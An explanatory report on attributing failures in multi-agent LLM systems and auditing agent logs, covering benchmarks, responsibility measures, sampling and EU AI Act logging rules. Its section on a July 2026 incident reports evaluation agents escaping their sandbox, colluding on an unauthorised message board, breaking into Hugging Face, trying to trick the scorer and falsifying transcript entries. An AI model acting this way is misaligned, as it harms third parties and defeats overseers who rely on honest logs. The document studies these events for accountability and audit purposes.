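Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is coarser because one agent may act many times in a run.

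*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2025 results, models that read a whole run at once identified the responsible agent 51–54% of the time but the step that caused the failure only 12.5–13.5% of the time. Models found the step more often when they read the run step by step. When a model reading this way also had the correct answer to the task, it found the step in 25.5% of the CaptainAgent runs and 7.0% of the Magentic-One runs, according to figures reproduced in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

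Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on TraceElephant, their own set of 220 failed runs from the same two systems and SWE-Agent, which repairs software. They also had an agent search the log, with and without the ability to rerun suspicious steps. The figures below are averages for models that had the full log and the correct answer.

| Way of reading | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
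| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| By halving | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| An agent searches the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| An agent searches the log and reruns steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Here, reading the whole log at once worked better than reading it step by step. Chen and colleagues suspect that their longer logs overloaded the model when it received them piece by piece. Halving probably does badly because the model can't recover after choosing the wrong half. When the model wasn't given the correct answer, the best step accuracy fell from 33.3% to 27.6%. A company investigating a double payment knows what should have happened, so 33.3% is the better guide.

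Low figures like these should be compared with guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reran the original all-at-once method with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method's accuracy was close to the published values but not reliably better than that of a rule that guesses from a step's position alone.

### Training a model on replayed failures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a model to find the step that caused a failure. Human labels were too scarce, so they produced more than 2,000 labelled failures automatically, in two ways. For a run that had failed, they gave another model, DeepSeek-R1, the log and the correct answer, and it proposed a correction to the first step. Software then reran everything after that step. If the run still failed, they tried the next step, and so on until a correction made the run succeed. For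 a run that had succeeded, they corrupted one action and kept the result if the run then failed, so they knew the decisive step in advance.

They used these examples to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. Half of each score was for naming the right agent, and half was for how close the answer came to the right step. An answer that was off by one step got 61% of the step half, and one that was off by two got 14%.

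The table gives step accuracy on Who&When without the correct answer.

| Model | Magentic-One runs (58) | CaptainAgent runs (126) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% | 37.3% |

Training clearly improved the small model, but the paper's claim that it beats much larger models is weaker than it sounds. The difference between 20.7% and 19.0% of 58 runs is a single run, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the other set. The paper also puts existing models' accuracy "generally below 10%", which is true of most of them on the Magentic-One runs, but the larger models scored higher than that on the CaptainAgent runs.

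The automatic labels can also be wrong because agents behave partly at random. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if rerun from any of its first three steps without a correction. The published procedure tries one correction per step and stops at the first success. Even if all three steps were harmless, the probability that it would label one of them as the cause is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Rerunning from each step several times with the original action would show how often the run succeeds by chance.

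### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting an error in a successful run is an easy way to label the step that caused a failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned success into failure. The result is 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error.

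Models do very well on these runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the runs with a single agent because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) get high scores without using a language model. Their program represents each step by its words, word pairs and short strings of characters, and gives rarer ones more weight. It learns by comparing the labelled step with other steps in the same run, then ranks the steps of new runs. They compared it with two small neural networks, ASCon and *StepFinder* (2026), and trained all three separately on each dataset.

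| Method | Step accuracy, planted errors (Who&When Pro) | Step accuracy, natural failures (TraceElephant) |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% |

Besides the origin of the errors, the two columns differ in run length and sample size. The runs with planted errors averaged about six steps and the natural ones about 27, so a random guess would succeed far more often on the planted errors. Duan and colleagues also had 6,257 planted failures and only 218 natural ones.

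*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) provides separate evidence that planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. On a dataset containing both kinds, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time, and so couldn't compare steps, tied with GPT-4.1 overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors but worse on the natural ones. Planted errors may leave traces in the wording that natural errors don't.

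Other methods try to avoid using planted errors. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model only on successful runs to recognise steps that depart from them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from step to step and claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. However, it also reports that every method it compared was still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

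The company should expect performance closer to the results on natural failures than to those on planted ones. The best result on TraceElephant's natural failures is still 33.3%, from the agent that could rerun steps. A model's answer is therefore a lead to investigate. Someone then has to make the correction, rerun the task and see whether the outcome changes, which is the "executed counterfactual" in the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026).

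### Late symptoms and missing inputs

Errors often surface long after they happen. In one of AgenTracer's test cases, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. An agent downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the evidence for this appeared only at step 11. Untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a programming error at step 6, which was the first visible problem. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Magentic-One. Their method identified 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first.

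Many logs also omit what the agents read. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their full inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the inputs and the system description from their own logs, the log-searching agent's accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%. This is another reason to store the full context.

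Even with a full log, a model can fail to identify the step that caused a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses software that first collects suspicious steps and then chooses among them. The software never flagged the critical step in 42.1% of its mistakes, and in another 40.1% it flagged that step but chose a different one.

### When experts disagree

The labels are partly a matter of judgement. When In and colleagues had three experts mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs, all three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked, and just one expert had marked 56.1%. They disagreed partly because people have different ideas of the right approach. An expert who thinks an agent should search the web first will count writing code as an error, while another will accept it.

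The researchers conclude that models seemed bad at attribution because earlier tests allowed only one right answer. They compared a model's ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' combined ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams and 0.44 on runs by hand-designed ones. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13, respectively. Combining models from different companies usually did better than asking one model several times.

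Their conclusion goes too far. A score of 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the experts disagreed partly because they could mark as many steps as they liked. When Chen and colleagues asked their own experts for a single decisive step, agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That level of agreement makes some of the labels doubtful, but it can't explain why models find only about a third of the steps.

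### The limit or the missed duplicate

In the invoice case, experts could agree on every fact and still choose different steps as the cause. The second payment went through only because the limit had been raised and the duplicate was missed. If we assume for simplicity that a person checking the invoice would certainly have caught the duplicate, correcting either step would have prevented the loss. Which step the experts choose then depends on how they define the cause.

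Who&When's rule picks the change of limit because it came first. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching an error and doesn't, they attribute the failure to that agent, since the system could still have recovered until then, so their rule picks the missed duplicate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also looks for a failure's origin, the earliest step that departed from the right course in a way that led to the failure. That is arguably when the optimising agent treated the expired memo as current policy.

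| Rule | Step at fault | Agent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sufficient correction (Who&When) | Raising the limit | Optimising agent |
| Failure becomes inevitable (TraceElephant) | Missing the duplicate | Approving agent |
| Earliest deviation (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) | Accepting the expired memo | Optimising agent |

The choice matters if two vendors supplied the two agents and the contract makes the vendor of the agent "at fault" pay. The company should define "at fault" before anything goes wrong. For repairs, it can fix both steps without deciding which agent was at fault.

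The tools add their own bias because they normally examine one run at a time. Unless the company has first linked the two runs, a tool that reads only the payment run can't identify the limit change as the cause, so it will tend to attribute the failure to the approving agent.

### Degrees of responsibility

A rule that picks a single step hides the fact that the loss had two causes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give every cause a score instead:

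degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0. In their example, a candidate wins a vote by 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. Each of the 11 voters therefore scores 1/6. If the vote had really been 6–5, each of the six would score 1.

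In the invoice case, the loss depends on the raised limit, because a person would have caught the duplicate if the limit had not been raised. Nothing else has to change, so k = 0 and the raised limit scores 1. The missed duplicate also scores 1, by the same reasoning.

Suppose a different invoice goes to two human reviewers, and the company pays as soon as either signs. The invoice is a duplicate, and both sign at the same time. If one had refused, the other's signature would still have released the money. Each signature becomes decisive only after one change, the other reviewer's refusal, so k = 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2.

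The score depends on the rule as well as on what the reviewers did. If the company had required both signatures, either reviewer could have stopped the payment by refusing, and each would score 1 for the same mistake. The order of events matters too. If the first signature released the money and the second arrived a minute later, the first reviewer scores 1/2 and the second 0, because the second signature didn't cause the payment. Chockler and Halpern reach the same result for two children who throw stones at a bottle when one stone arrives first. An investigator needs accurate times in the log to tell these cases apart.

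The measure also helps with the 15 small increases in the limit, each of which has a causal contribution of 0 by Hu and colleagues' formula. The company would have to undo five of them to send the €14,000 invoice to a person, so k = 4 and each increase scores 1/5. With this score, the increases are at least identified as causes.

Like Hu and colleagues' contributions, these scores aren't shares of the blame, since they can add up to more than 1. They total 2 for the two factors in the invoice case and 3 for the 15 edits. The scores match people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their answers better than a simple test of whether each person's action had made the difference.

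### From cause to blame

A step can be decisive without being a mistake. Suppose the manager had written "raise the automatic payment limit to €20,000" and had the authority to order it. The optimising agent would have followed the instruction correctly, but Who&When's rule would still select the agent's change to the limit. The rule applies only to the agents' actions and treats the user's request as fixed, so it can never select the manager's instruction.

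Chockler and Halpern's measure can include the instruction if the investigator lists it as a possible cause. If the agent would have left the limit alone without the instruction, the instruction also scores 1. But the investigator has to think of listing it, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of factors may not be obvious.

They also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew. Blame is the degree of responsibility that the person should have expected before acting, averaged over the possibilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

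Suppose good tests had shown that the approving agent misses one duplicate in 100. For any duplicate that then arrived, whoever raised the payment limit should have expected a responsibility of 1 with probability 0.01 and of 0 otherwise, so their degree of blame is 0.01. If the tests had shown one miss in ten, it would be 0.1. In the invoice case, nobody had tested the agent on invoices above €5,000, but Chockler and Halpern let an investigator use what the person should have known instead of what they did know. Their measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, so they don't offer it as a measure of moral responsibility. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also considers how normal or typical each event was.

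Some attribution tools try to judge each of an agent's actions by the information available at that step. *CoLFA* (2026) instructs its judging model to do this, but also gives it the correct answer to the task, which may bias its judgment with hindsight. Other researchers avoid the problem by discarding difficult cases, which a company can't do with its own losses. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

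*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, investigates a failure before anyone retrains a model because of it. It collects the instructions and tool descriptions the model had at the time, along with any recent changes to them, and judges the model's action against those instructions. Where possible, it also reruns the case, changing only the model, the instructions or a tool each time. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that nobody trains the model to work around a broken tool.

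## Auditing agent records in practice

Methods for attributing a failure start from a run already known to have failed, but an auditor usually starts with many records and only a suspicion. Suppose the company in the invoice case asks an outside auditor to check whether the 10,000 automatic payments it made in the past year include others like the double payment it already knows about.

### The question and the expected records

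Auditors should ask questions they can answer from the records, such as "Did every automatic payment fall under a limit that an authorised person had approved?" They can check this one payment at a time, whereas nothing in the records could establish whether the approving agent is safe. The question also determines which records should exist. For each payment, the auditor needs the invoice, the agent's context, the version of the payment rules and the bank's reference number. Each version of the rules should have a change record that names an approver.

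Auditors should write down their questions before opening the log. Those who start with the log tend to ask about what it records, and may never notice that it has no field for the approver.

The next step is to test whether the records are complete by comparing them with a source the company doesn't control, which for payments is the bank statement. The auditor traces each payment on the statement to the log to find payments that nobody logged, then traces each logged payment to the statement to find any that never left the bank. Both checks are necessary because the log still has the right number of payments if one is missing and another is invented.

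No bank keeps a list of changes to the payment limit, but the payments provide indirect evidence of them. If the bank statement shows an automatic payment above €5,000 in a week when the change log gives a limit of €5,000, either the log is missing a change or the software ignored the limit. Witnesses can't replace this check, because they protect only the changes that somebody logged.

### How many payments to examine

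Software can run some checks on all 10,000 payments, such as searching for two payments with the same supplier, amount and invoice number. Other checks need a person, for example to read the agent's context and judge whether it should have paid, so the auditor does those on a sample.

If a fault occurs at rate p, a randomly chosen payment is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n payments are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, that probability has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

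n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Fault rate | Faulty payments in 10,000 | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. With exactly ten faulty payments among 10,000, about 2,600 would be enough.

If none of the 299 sampled payments has a fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but the full set could still contain nearly 100 faulty payments.

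A random sample is likely to miss a single event unless it covers most of the log. If the log has 10,000 entries, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including the entry for the night the limit changed. A 95% chance would require examining 9,500 entries. The auditor should examine every workflow update in full, which is feasible because there are usually far fewer updates than payments. The auditor should also check every payment whose amount falls between the old limit and the new one, and sample the remaining payments.

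The auditor has to draw the sample, and should do so only after the company has handed over the complete list of cases. Otherwise, the company could pick clean cases or, if it knew the selection in advance, tidy up those records.

### Reconstruction and controls

For each selected payment, the auditor works back from the bank transfer to the model call, the context, the version of the rules and the person who approved that version. It helps to mark every link as recorded, inferred, claimed by an agent or missing. If the harness didn't log which limit it applied, the auditor may be able to infer it by comparing the time of the payment with the time the limit changed, as long as the two systems' clocks agree.

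The auditor needs to test both the design of the controls and their operation. To test the design, the auditor can have the optimising agent request a €20,000 limit without approval in a test copy of the system, and see whether the payment service rejects it. To test the operation, the auditor compares every change made during the year with its approval. The approval times are also worth checking, because a manager who approved 40 changes in two minutes probably didn't read them.

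The audit report should connect each gap in the records to the conclusion it affects. For example, "Nobody can tell whether the 212 payments in March complied with an approved limit, because the company kept no copy of the rules" is much more useful than "The March records are incomplete."

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face tested this kind of work on a much larger scale. OpenAI was evaluating its models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses when some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face didn't know where the attack came from when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The post attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and said that the model behind it was still unknown.

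OpenAI later described its side in a technical report. After reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The report dates this to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems, with no sign yet that it was connected to the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they reported this, they learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the outside account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing these details.

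Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction of the intrusion on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from the agents' own logs, some of which it retrieved from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion, and matched them to its platform logs. The figure of 17,600 therefore includes only the actions that investigators could recover.

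Hugging Face could count actions much better than it could count agents. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a single agent framework, and the summary a week later still referred to "the agent". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then sent three researchers to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The figure of 700 comes from an AI model's classification of the transcripts and includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for credentials.

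Shared credentials made it harder to tell the agents apart. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login for an internal software service, but it removed this login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion. During the intrusion, the agents sent one another leaked Hugging Face user credentials, so a log entry under one of those accounts could have come from the account's owner or from any agent that had read the message.

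| Investigator and main records | What the records could show | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: platform logs and recovered agent logs | What the attackers did on its systems, when, and which data they reached | Which company's agents were responsible, until OpenAI got in touch, or how many there were |
| OpenAI: security alerts, preserved files and agent transcripts | Which evaluation and models were involved, and what had happened in the weeks before | That its agents were behind the publicly reported attack, until Hugging Face recognised the credentials |
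| METR and Redwood Research: over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | How the agents worked together and what reasons they wrote down | Activity missing from the transcripts, events outside the agreed dates, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards |

The investigators also disagree about the motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chains of thought, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The chains of thought are better evidence of motive than the actions alone, but they may omit the real cause, and Wijk and colleagues mostly relied on an AI model to read them.

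### A completeness test that changed the findings

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

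OpenAI then supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. These covered every run of the evaluation in the period whose transcript mentioned the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a particular agent. They concluded that the agents in the larger set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity.

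The test was good, and any auditor with two overlapping sources can copy it, but the first claim is slightly too strong for a sample of this size. If 99 of 100 messages have a known author, the 95% confidence interval for the true share starts just below 95%. The message board and the transcripts also came from the same company, OpenAI, so the test could reveal discrepancies between them but not events missing from both.

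The larger set changed the findings as well as the level of confidence. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, which the researchers discovered only on their third visit. Some of their early searches covered just 10 to 30 transcripts. At a 7% rate, a random sample of 10 transcripts has a 48% chance of including no falsifications, and a sample of 30 has an 11% chance. A sample needs 42 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

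OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This appears to conflict with what Wijk and colleagues found, unless the transcripts they received differ from those logs. Because OpenAI doesn't control Hugging Face's server logs, they could help settle the matter for the activity that reached Hugging Face's systems.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test favours busy stretches with many clock readings, so errors are probably larger elsewhere. The estimates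 are precise enough to show which day a plan began, but could easily fail to show which of two agents acted first.

### Reading logs with AI

Wijk and colleagues had six days, too little time for anyone to read the 1,300 transcripts. Many contained several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days.

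Wijk and colleagues call their AI readers "often-unreliable" and give examples of their mistakes, but no overall error rate. In a search for agents that had considered alerting a person, only three to six of the ten cases the AI reader flagged were real. Another reader overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and one made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed several that the researchers found in other ways. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

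The available comparisons with human graders suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested scanners, which are programs that use a model to look for specific problems in transcripts. The scanners were generally more likely to flag transcripts that people considered faulty. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags for tool failures had almost no relation to the human grades. A company can't assume that a model that detects one kind of fault well will detect another.

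Even a fairly accurate AI reader produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose ten of the company's 10,000 payments are faulty, and the reader catches 90% of faulty payments but also flags 2% of sound ones. It will flag about nine faulty payments and 200 sound ones, so only about 4% of its flags will be correct. This still helps a lot, because a person can check 209 payments instead of 10,000. The missed payment is a bigger problem, because it is one of about 9,800 unflagged payments, and a random check of 299 of them has only a 3% chance of finding it.

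Missed faults also increase the sample an auditor needs. If the reader detects a share d of the faults it examines, the formula becomes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − dp).

For a fault rate of 1%, a reader that detects only half the faults needs a sample of 598 instead of 299. To estimate the reader's detection rate, d, the company can give it old cases in which people have already found faults. Planted faults would probably inflate the estimate, as they do in research on failure attribution.

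Much of an audit doesn't need a model's judgement. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent runs, separates scanners that extract recorded facts, such as a person's approval of a tool call, from scanners that use a model to classify behaviour. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes both a text search for commands that failed because the program wasn't installed and a scanner that uses a model to judge whether an agent refused its task. In the invoice audit, ordinary software can check amounts, approvals and rule versions. The auditor can reserve the model for questions like whether the agent had reason to suspect a duplicate.

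When a model classifies cases, it needs a "none of these" option. *Transect* warns that without one, the model's labels can be consistent and still wrong. For the same reason, agreement between two AI readers is weak evidence that either is right. Two readers are more useful for reducing misses, if a person examines every case that either one flags. This finds more faults but also produces more false alarms, which is probably a good trade when a single fault can cost €14,000.

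The choice of model to read the records can also bias the results. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no specific sign that the model had misled them, but they couldn't rule it out.

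A model from a different vendor would avoid that conflict, but it may refuse the work. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI's filters also blocked requests from Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI turned the filters off. An auditor should therefore test a suitable model before an incident.

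AI readers can also produce more text than the auditors can read. The AI readers at OpenAI wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they had no time to read much of the output from several searches. An auditor could require every AI finding to cite the exact log entries behind it, and have a person open those entries before the finding goes into the report.

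### Independence, access and redaction

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for this investigation. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment from companies for its risk assessments, although they provide it with access and tokens. Not charging a fee removes one source of pressure, but the audited company can still influence the result through the scope, data, tools and text, and OpenAI was involved in all four.

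OpenAI set the investigation period, from 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI added one of the seven questions. The researchers had to request data from OpenAI's systems rather than retrieve it themselves. They couldn't question the model that drove most of the attack, which OpenAI says it had deactivated.

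Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited METR's researchers back twice. It gave them the larger set of transcripts after they reported that the first was incomplete, and let them interview nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI appears to have cooperated, but METR was there by agreement, so the company could have ended access after the first visit, when METR had seen about 30% of the activity. A legal duty to undergo audits would make access depend less on the company's goodwill.

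OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. In return, METR published a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, has a similar statement. Such statements are better than silent redaction because readers learn whether the auditor considers the cuts important, but readers still have to take the auditor's word for it. An auditor could offer more assurance by depositing the full report with a regulator or another outside body.

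Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the pressure on them. They write that they didn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any auditor who depends on companies for future invitations faces the same pressure.

The published accounts aren't fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, and OpenAI's report draws on work by METR and Redwood Research, who in turn relied on OpenAI's data. Agreement among all three accounts therefore doesn't amount to three separate confirmations. The strongest evidence for the link between the companies is still the matching details from 20 July, because each side had collected its own before they compared them.

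### Visibility without consequences

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without Knowing* that seeing inside a system isn't enough to hold it to account. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power or the duty to act on it. Too much material can hide the important parts, intentionally or not, and a person can look at a system's inner workings without understanding them. Systems also change, so what an auditor sees today may not describe what ran last month. They want accountability to cover the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, though they don't reject transparency.

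Better logging alone would not have helped OpenAI before the intrusion, because people had seen the evidence and nobody with the authority to stop the evaluations did so. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Its report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time, and acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

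Previously, no rule connected what people saw to what they had to do. OpenAI now says that when its monitoring system raises a severe alert, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It also plans to specify who may stop an evaluation. An auditor could check whether teams follow the alert rule by listing every severe alert, when the team responded and what it decided. But if only OpenAI's own committees receive the results, the company is still accountable only to itself.

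Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum, and publishing a detailed timeline doesn't create one. On 3 August, after quoting Hugging Face's account, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law, a question that only a body with the power to bring charges can answer.

In the invoice case, the company can arrange most of this before the audit begins. The auditor could report to the board's audit committee instead of the manager whose instruction the auditor is examining. Each finding would have a named owner and a deadline. If the auditor finds that an agent can raise payment limits without approval, the agent would lose that permission until someone fixes the fault. Three months later, the auditor would request another €20,000 limit in the test system and check whether the payment service rejects it.

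## What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on recording what AI systems do, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that pays suppliers normally falls outside that class, so the Act doesn't require the company in the invoice case to log its agents' actions. The company's other legal duties mostly concern the invoices and the people named in them.

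### Agents outside the high-risk class

The EU AI Act can class an AI system as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and machinery.

Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how autonomous it is. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Agents that pay bills, write software, track stock or answer routine customer questions are not, even if they rewrite their own code, unless their output feeds into a listed use. The credit entry covers only the creditworthiness of people, so it doesn't include an agent that checks a supplier company's finances. Even within the listed areas,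 the Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never those that profile people.

The optimising agent could still move the workflow into the regulated class without anyone at the company deciding to. It might, for example, try to cut the backlog by measuring how each clerk works and assigning invoices accordingly. Annex III covers systems meant to monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their individual behaviour.

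In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and narrowed the product route. Software whose only purpose is automation, convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component merely because it runs inside a regulated machine.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the legislators gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for it. A system already in use when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only after a significant change in its design. An agent that redesigns such a system's workflow could therefore bring it under the rules.

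### Automatic logs under Article 12

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have three purposes:

- to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- to help the provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market, monitor it after release;
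- to help the deployer, the party that uses it, monitor its operation.

A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must at least be able to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant to the three purposes. An agent that screens job applicants could arguably comply without storing the full context of each decision, although an investigator might need that context to explain a rejection.

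Article 12 does not expressly require logs to be tamper-proof or even tamper-evident. The Act's cybersecurity article requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might apply that requirement to an intruder who edits the logs, but it would be much harder to apply it to the system's own operator, who is an authorised insider. A provider could therefore plausibly comply with Article 12 without hash chains or witnesses, although these are good evidence of honest record-keeping.

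### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 concerns what a system can record, while Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data-protection law in particular may require a company to delete personal data sooner, in which case the methods for erasing data without breaking a hash chain are useful.

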